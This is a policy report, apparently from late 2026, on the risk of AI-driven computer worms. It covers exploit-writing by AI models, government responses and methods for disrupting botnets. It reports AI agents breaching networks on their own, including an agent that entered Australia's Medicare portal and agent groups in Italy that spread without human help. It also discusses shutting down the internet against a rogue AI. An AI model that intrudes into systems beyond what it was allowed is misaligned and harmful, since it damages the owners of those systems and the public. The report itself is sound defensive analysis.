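In the AI case, the developer releases the model openly, with no safeguards. The first wave also covered how the risk would change under two other policies.

In the first case, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and tries to block ways around the refusals. In the second case, the developer gives the unrestricted model to four large software companies and three vetted security-testing organisations four months before everyone else. The public has only a restricted version during those months, and then the developer releases the full model openly.

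The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release. Individual forecasters disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect.

Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly the less skilled attackers. Many worried that a sophisticated group would steal the AI model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits as a service. Companies would also struggle to tell attackers from legitimate security researchers, and an AI model that refuses both gives defenders less help. Stopping less skilled attackers would still help a lot if the threat model is correct and lone hackers are the most willing to release a worm.

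The main complaint about the four-month head start was that it is too short. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that users of widely used software install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months. That would leave defenders 1 to 3.5 months to find the flaws and write the patches, and many less common products get patches more slowly. A longer head start would also let companies use the model to check new software before selling it, which Halstead and Righetti expect to start helping after 6 to 12 months. Some respondents thought the eventual open release would cancel much of the gain.

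### The survey is already out of date

Halstead and Righetti described a capability and asked experts and superforecasters when AI would reach it. The median expert's answer is 2031 in their summary and 2032 in their main text. The median superforecaster's answer is 2029 in the summary and 2030 in the main text. These dates now look much too late.

When the survey closed in January 2026, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits for them. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, produced 181 from the same flaws. In another test, it wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

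None of the exploits that Halstead and Righetti reviewed met all four conditions for an elite exploit. The closest worked against FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on too few machines to qualify. But Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an openly released model as good as Mythos, without safeguards, would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits. Open-weight models have tended to catch up with the best closed ones in less than a year, so such a model may be released soon.

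The estimates of damage have aged better than the dates, because respondents had to assume that AI already had the capability.

### Does a worm need an elite exploit?

The Toronto experiment seems to undermine the approach of testing AI models for elite exploits. Guan and colleagues built a worm that took over most of a test network by exploiting published flaws, weak passwords and other common mistakes. If those are enough, an AI model could make a dangerous worm possible even when a test for elite exploits finds nothing.

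The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because they deal with different parts of an outbreak. An elite exploit lets a worm spread quickly from one organisation to another across the internet without anyone's help. EternalBlue could do this because many Windows computers in 2017 left their file-sharing service open to the internet. Firewalls now usually block that access. The Toronto worm started inside an easy test network, so its success is little evidence of whether it could get into thousands of separate companies.

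Halstead and Righetti also do not claim that elite exploits are necessary. Their reviewers suggested three other routes to a comparable disaster: combining many weaker exploits, relying on users to take some action, and using a worm that changes its own code after release. Halstead and Righetti left these for later research and noted that AI might make them possible sooner. The Toronto worm combines the first and third routes.

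People disagree about how much protection the lack of an elite exploit gives. NotPetya used its elite exploits only to spread inside companies' networks, and it still did perhaps $10 billion of damage. The Toronto worm suggests that AI could do some of that spreading without an elite exploit. An attacker would still need a way into many companies at once, but a convincing email or a compromised supplier, like the one NotPetya used, might provide it.

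The Lloyd's scenarios also weaken the case for treating elite exploits as essential. In all three, the worm enters each company through an email attachment that an employee has to open, which doesn't meet the first condition for an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti's upper limit of $150 billion therefore comes from a worm that gets in without one.

The best reason to think a Toronto-type worm would do less damage than that is its slow spread. A company that notices the worm on the second day can disconnect the machines that aren't yet infected. If nobody notices, or if the attacker waits to destroy data until the worm has spread widely, the slow spread limits the damage much less.

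### Using these numbers for planning

Governments can reasonably plan for a worm that costs tens of billions of dollars. One worm has probably already cost about $10 billion, even though the attacker was targeting a single country. Governments can also treat elite-exploit ability in an AI model as a warning sign, since the authors and both groups of respondents agree that it would raise the risk several times over. But a model without this ability is not necessarily safe, because the Toronto worm spread through its network without an elite exploit.

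These figures don't show how likely an attack is in 2027. The experts' $67 billion is not a forecast, because the survey answers depend on a hypothetical AI capability. Neither the survey nor the risk model covers a worm that adapts as it spreads.

These estimates are more useful for deciding whether a defence is worth its price. If widely available AI added $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage, a measure that removed a tenth of it would be worth $100 million to $1 billion a year. Even $100 million a year would fund a lot of research and patching. The estimates also leave out harm that is hard to price, such as the operations English hospitals cancelled during WannaCry, so a health service would have good reason to spend more than the economic figures suggest.

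## What have governments done about AI-run attacks?

Governments have responded to the rise in AI-run attacks mainly with warnings and advice. The FBI is running a 90-day campaign to prepare American organisations, and the UK is helping small firms pay for basic security checks. After attackers got into its own networks, Canada warned that it might take services offline for patching. The European Union imposes more legal duties, though most predate these attacks. Almost all of this is ordinary security practice, which would slow an AI-driven worm but was not designed for software that copies itself.

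| | Who leads | What the government can require | Money | What it asks of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FBI, with CISA and the NSA | Federal civilian agencies must follow CISA's patching orders; the advice to companies is voluntary | None for organisations that join the FBI campaign | Follow six recommendations and report break-ins early |
| Canada | Treasury Board and the Cyber Centre | Departments must follow Treasury Board policies; the Cyber Centre's advice to others is voluntary | C$13.3 million in 2025–26 for government-wide monitoring | Patch, divide up networks and report incidents |
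| United Kingdom | NCSC | Regulators oversee essential services; a bill would let ministers add new duties | 75% off a basic security certificate for small firms | Fix familiar weaknesses and get certified |
| European Union | National agencies | Organisations in 18 sectors must manage cyber risks and report serious incidents, or face fines | A reserve of incident-response firms | Meet the legal duties and follow national alerts |

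### The FBI's Countershift campaign

The FBI's Countershift campaign runs from 30 November 2026 to 1 March 2027. Caputo (2026), in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*, reports that all 55 FBI field offices are taking part, with expertise from CISA and the NSA. Any organisation can join, including small businesses, police departments and county governments. Most businesses first deal with their local FBI office after an attack, and the bureau wants to reach them earlier. It also wants victims to report sooner so that it can warn others.

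*As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace* (gHale, 2026) lists six changes the FBI sees in the threat and the response the FBI recommends to each. US agencies now often write "super intelligence", or SI, where others write AI. The FBI's list does not mention worms, so the last column is an inference from the Toronto experiment and earlier outbreaks.

| Change in the threat | What the FBI recommends | Likely effect on an AI-driven worm |
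|---|---|---|
| Automated tools break in faster | Decide in advance who can act in an emergency, confirm that protection covers every affected system, and cut off hijacked accounts | Could be large, if defenders disconnect machines before the worm reaches them |
| Attackers steal passwords and keys built into software | Know what each key can reach and how to shut it off | Could be large, since a worm can use stolen passwords to spread |
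| Attackers hide malicious code in updates from trusted companies | Check updates before installing them, and be ready to remove a bad one | Might block the route NotPetya used to get into companies |
| Organisations connect AI tools to their systems before adding controls | Limit what the tools can do, and require a person's approval for important decisions | Small, though useful against self-copying prompts like Morris II |
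| Attackers pose as job applicants, employees or suppliers | Confirm who someone is before giving them access | Small once the worm is inside |
| Attacks disable the systems needed for recovery | Plan how to keep essential services running, and check that systems are safe before bringing them back | Limits the damage and the risk of reinfection, but not the first spread |

The first recommendation is probably the most important for a fast attack. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, said that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Otto (2026) notes in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* that the FBI did not say how common this was. But a three-hour attack on a Saturday night could be over before anyone finds the person with authority to disconnect a server.

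Leatherman says organisations should decide in advance which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*). A hospital, for example, could let its security software isolate an office laptop automatically but require a duty manager's approval before cutting off the system that displays scans.

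The campaign's main weakness is that the organisations it advises may be unable to afford to follow its recommendations. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, thinks the recommendations are solid. But he told The IT Nerd, in *Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative* (2026), that such campaigns usually accomplish very little because they tend to reach people who already agree. He thinks money for local governments would make the difference. The English health service's experience with WannaCry also suggests that warnings alone achieve little.

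### CISA's guidance and the FBI's December warning

CISA published its own advice on 1 December. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) covers tools that use AI agents to automate parts of a break-in. The agency had responded to "numerous" incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It asks organisations to do three kinds of thing:

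- Give attackers less to aim at, by taking systems off the public internet where possible, patching the most dangerous flaws first, using logins that resist phishing, limiting what each account can do, and segmenting networks.
- Notice attacks sooner, by keeping logs on a separate protected system and watching for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.
- Rehearse the response, by naming people who can carry out containment steps that managers have already approved and tested.

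Segmentation and approved containment steps, both missing from the Toronto test network, would help most against a worm. The advice about outgoing traffic fits current attacks better than a worm. Today's agents often contact services outside the victim's network, whereas much of a Toronto-type worm's traffic would pass between infected machines inside it. A company that watched only outgoing connections could miss most of that internal traffic.

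CISA can order federal civilian agencies to act, and one of its standing directives sets out how they must prioritise security updates. Companies and state governments receive the same advice but don't have to follow it.

The scale of the problem is hard to judge from what the agencies have published. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected. The departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture had disclosed breaches in recent weeks, as had the CIA and the FBI. But these disclosures do not show that AI agents were involved in every case. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) links the frameworks to the breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, a non-profit that runs university entrance tests.

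On 5 December the FBI extended its November warning about one tool, ARTEX, to the whole class of such tools, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). It also added law enforcement to the list of targets and updated its technical advice. The warning doesn't include a count of incidents or the names of victims. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the agents, so none was a worm left to run by itself.

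### Who is in charge in Washington?

On 4 October, President Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force is a central part of what the White House calls a "whole-of-government effort". *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported the next day that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had no visible part in it. CISA was still missing a month later. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' warnings that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

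This concern seems reasonable. An intelligence director has better access to secrets about foreign hackers, but a water company that needs urgent help is more likely to have a contact at CISA. CISA still has a role in the government's wider response, however, because both it and the NSA contribute to Countershift.

CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, leaving roughly 2,400, and the administration asked Congress to cut about $500 million from the agency's budget of just under $3 billion. By November 2026 the White House was promoting new cybersecurity hires and initiatives, as Arcand (2026) reports in *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts*. New staff take time to become useful in an emergency, though. CISA has also told its employees what senior officials need to know about major threats and the agency's ability to respond, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA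 outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*.

The FBI's request for early reports also depends on companies being willing to share information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses an attacker used, with the government or one another. The law lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then revived it for short periods. An extension passed in early 2026 ran only to 30 September 2026.

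A lapse would not make sharing illegal, but it would give a company's lawyers a reason to check each report before it went out, and that delay matters a lot when an attack takes three hours. Legal risk is also only one reason companies hold back reports. Tim Starks reported in CyberScoop that Leatherman thinks companies share too little, partly because they misunderstand what the FBI does with their data.

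### The breach of Canadian government networks

On 30 November, Canada disclosed that it had detected unauthorised activity on government networks over several weeks, apparently by attackers using AI tools. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) warned that some public web pages and services might go offline while staff applied patches.

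The attackers got into an online system that companies use to apply for export permits. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, learned of the breach on 25 November and restored the system on 28 November, according to its *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026). The foreign minister, Anita Anand, said about 125,000 documents were affected, according to Associated Press' *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026). Permit applications can show what a company sells and to whom, so they could interest a foreign government as well as a criminal. Anand told officials to contact the affected users on 30 November.

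The prime minister, Mark Carney, acknowledged "some data compromise" and said advances in AI would make such threats more common. As of 1 December, authorities had not identified the attackers or disclosed the full extent of the breach, according to The News International's *Mark Carney says government data compromised after suspected AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).

The Canadian defence department's recruitment site was among the services that went offline for patching, according to Bureau of AI's *Canadian government networks hit by AI-enabled cyberattack that compromised data* (2026). Taking a service offline is crude, but it is one of the few steps any government took in the autumn that would work just as well against a worm. A disconnected server can't catch or spread a worm, whatever flaw the worm uses. A government can manage for a few days without a recruitment page, but not without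 hospital records or border control.

Canada's auditor general had pointed out weaknesses a year earlier. The audit, summarised in the Government of Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts*, found that the government had a sound plan and tools to defend itself, but that projects to detect attacks and coordinate the response were late. Only 85 of 204 federal organisations had to use the central internet service, and some small agencies did not use the central security services. An intruder could therefore go unnoticed in a small agency even if the central defences worked well. The foreign ministry is a large department, so these gaps in coverage may have had nothing to do with its breach.

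Shared Services Canada's *Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates* lists C$13.3 million in new funding in 2025–26 for a system that collects and analyses security records from across the government. Such a system could show, for example, that the same stolen password was used in three departments on the same night, which would be useful evidence of a worm.

In an earlier case, over the summer, unidentified AI agents tried to hack Library and Archives Canada. The government heard about the attempt from Transluce, an AI research organisation, which suggests that the government was not detecting every attack itself. It said it had no indication that the attempt had compromised any data. Cole (2026), in *An AI tried to hack Canada. Is that a warning?*, criticises the government for promoting AI while doing little to make its use safe, and cites the government's voluntary guidelines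 for data centres as a sign of how it plans to regulate.

### The UK's forecasts and small-business discount

The UK has published the most explicit forecasts. At the launch of the NCSC's Annual Review 2026 in early November, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), by the agency's chief technology officer, quotes the speech and a separate NCSC assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*.

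The assessment makes four main forecasts for the period to 2028. The percentages here are the usual ranges for the standard probability words used in UK intelligence assessments.

| Forecast | NCSC's wording | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Many systems will remain vulnerable to AI tools that find and exploit weaknesses | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| Russia, China and other states will routinely use AI in hacking | Highly likely | 80–90% |
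| Someone will have used AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Attackers will use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology | Likely | 55–75% |

The ransomware forecast is the most relevant to worms, though AI-powered malware does not necessarily copy itself. The forecast about vulnerable systems comes with a warning that attackers will worry less about losing access to a network if AI makes it easy to break in again. They can then be noisier and more destructive, and removing them achieves less unless the defender also fixes the way they got in. Worms have long had this advantage, because a neighbouring computer can reinfect one that has been cleaned.

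A more modest, practical measure is a discount on Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as firewalls and regular updates. Small and medium-sized firms that are new to it can get 75% off until the end of March 2027, or until the money runs out. The discount addresses the cost problem that Strand raised about Countershift, but it does not pay for replacing an old server.

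A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also let ministers extend security rules to more sectors and add new requirements without another act. The government plans to consult on using this power to help regulated organisations prepare for losing control of AI agents. As described, the plan mainly concerns an organisation's own agents rather than a criminal's worm, but some of the preparations, such as being able to cut off an agent's access quickly, would help with both.

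### The European Union and Switzerland

The EU relies more on legal duties. Its NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers most medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health and transport. These organisations must manage their cyber risks and, when they learn of a significant incident, send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

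Since September 2026, another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required makers of connected products to report flaws that attackers are using. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since 2025, set up a reserve of private incident-response firms that EU governments can call on in a large attack.

These laws would be useful in a worm outbreak, though they were not a response to AI agents. Reports due within 24 hours could show within a day or two that many companies had the same problem. That would be soon enough for a worm as slow as the Toronto one, but a worm as fast as WannaCry could do most of its damage before the first reports were due.

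National agencies in Europe have issued alerts much like the American ones. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, Claudia Plattner, said that Europe might face "an avalanche of new cyberattacks" if AI agents could carry them out cheaply. Switzerland confirmed its first AI-run attacks in at least two sectors.

Otto writes that the Italian agency saw attacks by groups of six AI agents, one of which assigned tasks to the others. After breaking into one machine, the agents used it to reach systems that were not directly connected to the internet. They compromised large numbers of systems within hours, without human help during the attacks, and sometimes wrote new malicious code to get past security tools. These attacks were closer to a worm than those the FBI has described, because the agents spread through a network on their own. But there is no indication that they installed copies of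 themselves on the machines they took over, so shutting down the system that ran them should still have stopped the attack.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

In Australia's most prominent case, one of OpenAI's own agents got into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By November the government was planning tougher rules for AI.

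The three-month delay shows a gap in the other countries' plans. Under both Countershift and NIS2, victims are supposed to report attacks, but they can't report an intrusion they haven't noticed. In the Medicare case, the company running the agent was better placed to discover what had happened. Requiring AI companies to promptly tell the owners of affected systems would help in such cases. It would not help against a worm running on an open-weight model, because no company would be monitoring it.

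### Is ordinary good practice enough?

The NCSC largely argues that basic security is still an adequate defence. Its notice of 24 November is titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, and CISA likewise says that the new AI tools do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. If attackers are exploiting the same flaws, fixing them should work whether the attacker is a person or an AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) calls good basic security the "most powerful and effective advantage" an organisation has.

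The Toronto experiment is good evidence for this view, because ordinary security measures could have blocked every path the worm took. These measures also protect against ordinary criminals, so they are easier to justify than a defence that helps only if someone releases a worm.

Relying on good practice alone has three serious problems. The first is lack of time. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says defenders now sometimes have only hours to react, where they once had days or weeks. Few organisations can test and install a patch on every machine that quickly, and a bad patch can cause an outage.

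Good security practice also does not stop every attack. GPT-6.2 Astra got through the UK's carefully secured Zero Energy network, although nobody was defending it at the time. A real example may already exist. Greig reports that, according to Amazon, Chinese hackers used an AI tool called Cairn while breaching several universities in Asia and allegedly discovered a zero-day with it. If they did find one, prompt patching would not have closed that vulnerability.

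The biggest problem is that many organisations will not follow the advice. The NCSC evidently expects this, since it thinks many systems will almost certainly still be vulnerable in 2028. Ignoring the advice matters more with a worm than with an ordinary break-in, which usually harms only the company and its customers, because a worm can also use the company's computers to attack others. Household devices such as televisions are a particular gap, because almost all of this guidance is for organisations and few households have IT staff.

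The NCSC is probably right that a well-run organisation can protect itself against most current attacks with familiar methods. Those methods may not be enough to prevent an outbreak across a country, which also needs a way to deal with machines that nobody has secured and help for victims when prevention fails. That help is already in short supply. Incident-response firms told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, and some were turning victims away.

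### What allied governments do together

Allied governments mostly share warnings and advice. In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement urging leaders to strengthen their defences. Canada's Cyber Centre then recommended separating key systems so that an attack is "less likely to spread". This is about as close as the official advice comes to describing a worm. The Centre also takes part in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives selected defenders access to a powerful model.

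Cooperation continued through the autumn. The Cyber Centre contributed to CISA's December guidance, which also refers readers to the British and Canadian alerts. Sharing guidance saves work and gives multinational companies consistent instructions. The EU has also joined an international initiative to make countries' cybersecurity labels for products compatible, which could eventually help buyers avoid badly secured devices.

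None of this commits one government to act when another reports an outbreak. After the Canadian breach, Carney pushed for international cooperation against AI-driven attacks, according to ABC News' *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had earlier suggested a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Cole argues that the board would have substance only if China and the United States joined, which the latter seemed unlikely to do. China's participation would also be difficult, since Microsoft says Chinese state-backed groups are among those using AI agents to break into foreign networks.

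## Who could stop a worm while it is spreading?

No single authority could stop a worm that had spread across several countries. The owner of an infected machine can disconnect it, an internet provider can block some of its traffic, and police with a court order can sometimes delete the malicious software remotely. The most successful operations so far took over the channel that criminals used to send commands to infected machines. A worm like the Toronto one may have no such channel. Defenders would then have to use more disruptive measures that depend on many people acting at once.

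### Redirecting the addresses a worm reports to

Many malicious programs regularly contact an internet domain, a name such as example.com, to collect instructions. Defenders who get control of the domain can point it at their own server, called a sinkhole. The infected machines then connect to the sinkhole, and the attacker loses contact with them.

A registry, the company that manages a group of domains, can redirect one voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that US prosecutors can also force the change by seizing a domain used in a crime or by getting a court order under laws against fraud and illegal interception. In 2014 they used such an order against GameOver Zeus, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control). Companies can also sue. In 2020 Microsoft won an order against the Trickbot botnet, relying partly on hacking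 and intellectual property law.

Redirection is quick when one registry controls the domain, but much harder when the attacker uses thousands of domains or none. Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, stored its servers' addresses in transactions on a blockchain, a public record copied across many computers. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* notes that nobody can take such a record offline by the usual means.

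### The Conficker Working Group

The largest attempt to cut off a worm this way began in 2009, against Conficker. The worm had appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it used. Every day, each infected computer generated a new list of 250 domains and tried to contact them. The worm's author needed to register only one of these domains to send out new code, so defenders had to block all 250.

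The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how the group tried to stop the Conficker worm. In one earlier attempt against a botnet, in late 2008, the security firm FireEye registered the domains of a spam botnet called Srizbi before the criminals could, but it ran short of money after about two weeks and the criminals regained control.

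Researchers worked out the formula Conficker used to generate its daily lists of domains, so they could predict the lists. At first a few people bought the domains one by one. In late January 2009 Microsoft asked the registry company Neustar for help, and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, agreed to waive its fees. It had never received such a request before. The volunteers started a mailing list on 28 January, met in Atlanta the following week and announced their group on 12 February.

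Thirty organisations eventually joined the group, though none could order anyone else to act. They included Microsoft, ICANN, the registry operators Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, antivirus firms such as Symantec and Kaspersky, and researchers from SRI International, Georgia Tech and the Shadowserver Foundation. China's registry, which has close ties to the government, quickly agreed to block its share of the domains.

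By the day of the announcement, the group had registered every Conficker domain for the next ten days. The worm's author responded with a new version, Conficker C. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domains a day, with endings belonging to more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the national registries to block them. Most cooperated, but some said they needed a court order, and a few said that blocking the domains would break their countries' rules.

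The group also made mistakes. In March it missed two of the older version's domains (three, according to another passage in the study), and more machines upgraded to Conficker C, which ended up on nearly a million computers.

On 1 April 2009 the group blocked every domain and nothing happened. But the blocking was incomplete, because Conficker C, which used no AI, could also pass code directly from one infected machine to another. A week later the worm's author used this feature to install fake antivirus software and a program that sent spam.

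A year after the outbreak began, the two original versions were still on an estimated 5 to 13 million computers. Conficker C had shrunk from more than a million internet addresses to between 300,000 and 400,000. Almost all of the 15 members whom The Rendon Group interviewed thought they had stopped the author from using the botnet for a major attack. This may give the group too much credit, since the publicity could have scared the author off, or the author may never have planned such an attack. Members were much more critical of the effort to clean infected machines, which one called an "absolute failure".

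The study mostly drew lessons about organisation. It recommended preparing for a long campaign, choosing leaders early and hiring two or three people for the daily work, because exhausted volunteers had made errors. Members also wished they had approached internet providers about infected customers more systematically from the start.

The study also called for a formal way to alert the US government. The government's cyber response team joined the mailing list only in mid-March, and one member described the government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". That was a little unfair, because the government had funded SRI's analysis of the worm. But private volunteers ran the response, and they took almost ten weeks from the outbreak to set up a shared mailing list.

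### Court-authorised clean-ups

The FBI has started removing malicious software from private machines without asking their owners first. Its main legal tool is Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which took effect in 2016. When the Justice Department proposed the rule, it complained that agents fighting a large botnet might need warrants from up to 94 federal courts at once. Under the rule, one judge can authorise remote searches when hackers have damaged computers in five or more court districts.

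The judge must still find probable cause, and agents normally have 14 days to carry out the warrant. They must make reasonable efforts to tell the owners, though a court can delay the notice, usually by up to 30 days. Prosecutors treat the malicious software as something agents may seize, either as evidence or as a tool of the crime.

The FBI used the rule in April 2021 to clean servers running Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system. Attackers had installed back doors on thousands of them. Many owners removed these after Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. The FBI removed one hacking group's back doors by sending a command through each one that made the server delete it. According to the Justice Department, the operation did not fix the underlying flaws or remove anything else the attackers had installed.

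In December 2023 the FBI deleted the KV botnet's software from hundreds of home and small-office routers. Chinese state hackers had been using the routers to hide the origin of attacks on infrastructure. Most of the routers were so old that their makers no longer issued updates. The FBI also blocked the routers' contact with the botnet, but the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* warned that restarting a router would remove the block and leave the router open to reinfection.

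The FBI removed PlugX, a Chinese spying program, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. French police and the security company Sekoia.io had worked out how to make PlugX delete itself. According to the Justice Department, the FBI tested the method and then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025. The most recent clean-up, described in the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), removed malicious software from just over 100 servers.

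These numbers are small compared with the 200,000 computers that WannaCry affected in a few days. Larger clean-ups are possible when the infected machines are all controlled from the same place. In 2019 French police took over the control server of a worm called Retadup and used it to remove the worm from about 850,000 computers. In 2023 the FBI took control of the central servers of a botnet called Qakbot and used them to send victims a file that would disconnect their computers from the botnet (Justice Department, 2023).

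Judges do not seem to be the main cause of delay. In the Qakbot case, agents acted four days after getting the warrant. Finding infected machines and testing a removal command take much longer. Skipping the tests would be dangerous because a faulty command could disable thousands of computers at once.

Critics worry about how much power a single warrant gives the government. Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, calls the operations against Chinese and Russian botnets a success but finds the legal theory behind them frightening. Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely Install Software On People's Computers* (2023) objected that the Qakbot warrant was five pages long, included little about probable cause and in effect let the FBI search every computer it sent its software to. The article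 also quoted an unnamed FBI source who said victims would not learn about the operation, but according to the warrant application, agents would collect addresses to notify them.

The Exchange, PlugX and Qakbot operations all relied on access that the attackers had set up. If a worm accepted no outside commands, the FBI would have to break into each machine through some other weakness. The rule does not clearly forbid this, but a judge might reasonably hesitate to approve it for a hospital's computers.

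### Filtering by internet providers

An internet provider can block the type of traffic a worm uses to spread, or move an infected customer to a restricted connection that reaches only repair tools. In August 2003, many providers blocked the traffic used by Blaster, a Windows worm. A provider can set up such a block within hours, without accessing anyone's computer.

Blocking works best against a worm with one distinctive method of attack. A worm that logs in with stolen passwords looks much like an employee working from home, and a provider cannot block all remote logins for long. Providers also don't see traffic that stays inside a company's network, where the Toronto worm did all its spreading.

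American internet providers mostly decide for themselves whether to block malicious traffic, under their contracts with customers. EU rules require providers to treat internet traffic equally, but make an exception for protecting network security. Germany goes further by letting its cybersecurity agency order providers with more than 100,000 customers to redirect malicious traffic and to send infected devices commands that remove the malware. In December 2024 the agency ordered providers to redirect traffic, which cut off up to 30,000 media players, digital picture frames and similar devices from the servers controlling the BadBox malware. Owners seldom clean cheap devices like these, which are the kind that Zhou and Freeman worry about, so other countries should consider a similar law.

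### Taking machines and services offline

Disconnecting a machine is the fastest measure and works whatever method the worm uses. An owner can do it in minutes without anyone's permission, as Canadian departments did with some public services in November.

A government's power to order systems disconnected is mainly limited to its own networks. In December 2020, after attackers had tampered with SolarWinds Orion, a network management product, CISA issued an emergency directive on a Sunday night ordering federal civilian agencies to disconnect the product by noon on Monday. CISA has no such power over a private hospital or a power company.

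Governments also have broader powers, but these are old and imprecise. A 1934 US law lets the president close wire communications during a war or the threat of one, but no president has used it to shut down part of the internet. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting communications. They can also direct the regulator, Ofcom, to restrict a communications provider's service to protect public safety or national security.

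Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers shutting down the whole internet as a last resort against an AI system that threatens catastrophe. For a worm, a shutdown would probably do more harm than good. It would stop patches from reaching vulnerable machines, and infected machines would resume spreading the worm when the connection returned.

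### Cutting off cloud computers and model downloads

A cloud company can isolate a rented machine within minutes if the customer has broken the contract or someone has hijacked the machine. Cloud companies own a large share of the GPUs that a Toronto-type worm needs, so a few of them acting quickly could remove much of the worm's ability to plan attacks. They could not reach the GPUs in universities, offices and gaming computers.

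Removing the model from download sites would help less, because it would stop the worm only if each new copy downloaded the model from one of those sites. In Palisade's tests, the agents themselves transferred the model files, and a worm that did the same would not need the site after its first infection.

No emergency law clearly authorizes either measure. American companies would act under their own terms of service, though prosecutors could try to get a court order. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

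### What would work without a central server?

Botnets without a central server are hard but not impossible to stop. In these peer-to-peer networks, the infected machines pass commands to one another. In 2017 the FBI dismantled one called Kelihos by feeding false addresses to its machines until they communicated only with an FBI server.

On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike and police forces in several countries did much the same to the Sality botnet, which had infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). Each infected machine kept a list of well-connected "super peers" that relayed messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than 20 Years*, the machines didn't check whether a super peer was genuine, so the defenders gradually replaced the real ones with their own. CrowdStrike's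 *Peer Pressure* (2026) says the takeover isolated more than 15,000 machines to which the operator had been able to send malicious software.

This is encouraging, but Sality was a slow-moving target with a design flaw. The Record reports that a CrowdStrike researcher called the operation the company's most complex botnet takeover, requiring extensive work to understand the software. Police work began in 2017, according to Europol. Conficker's author had already used encryption to stop outsiders from taking over that botnet, so the builder of a new worm might not leave a similar flaw.

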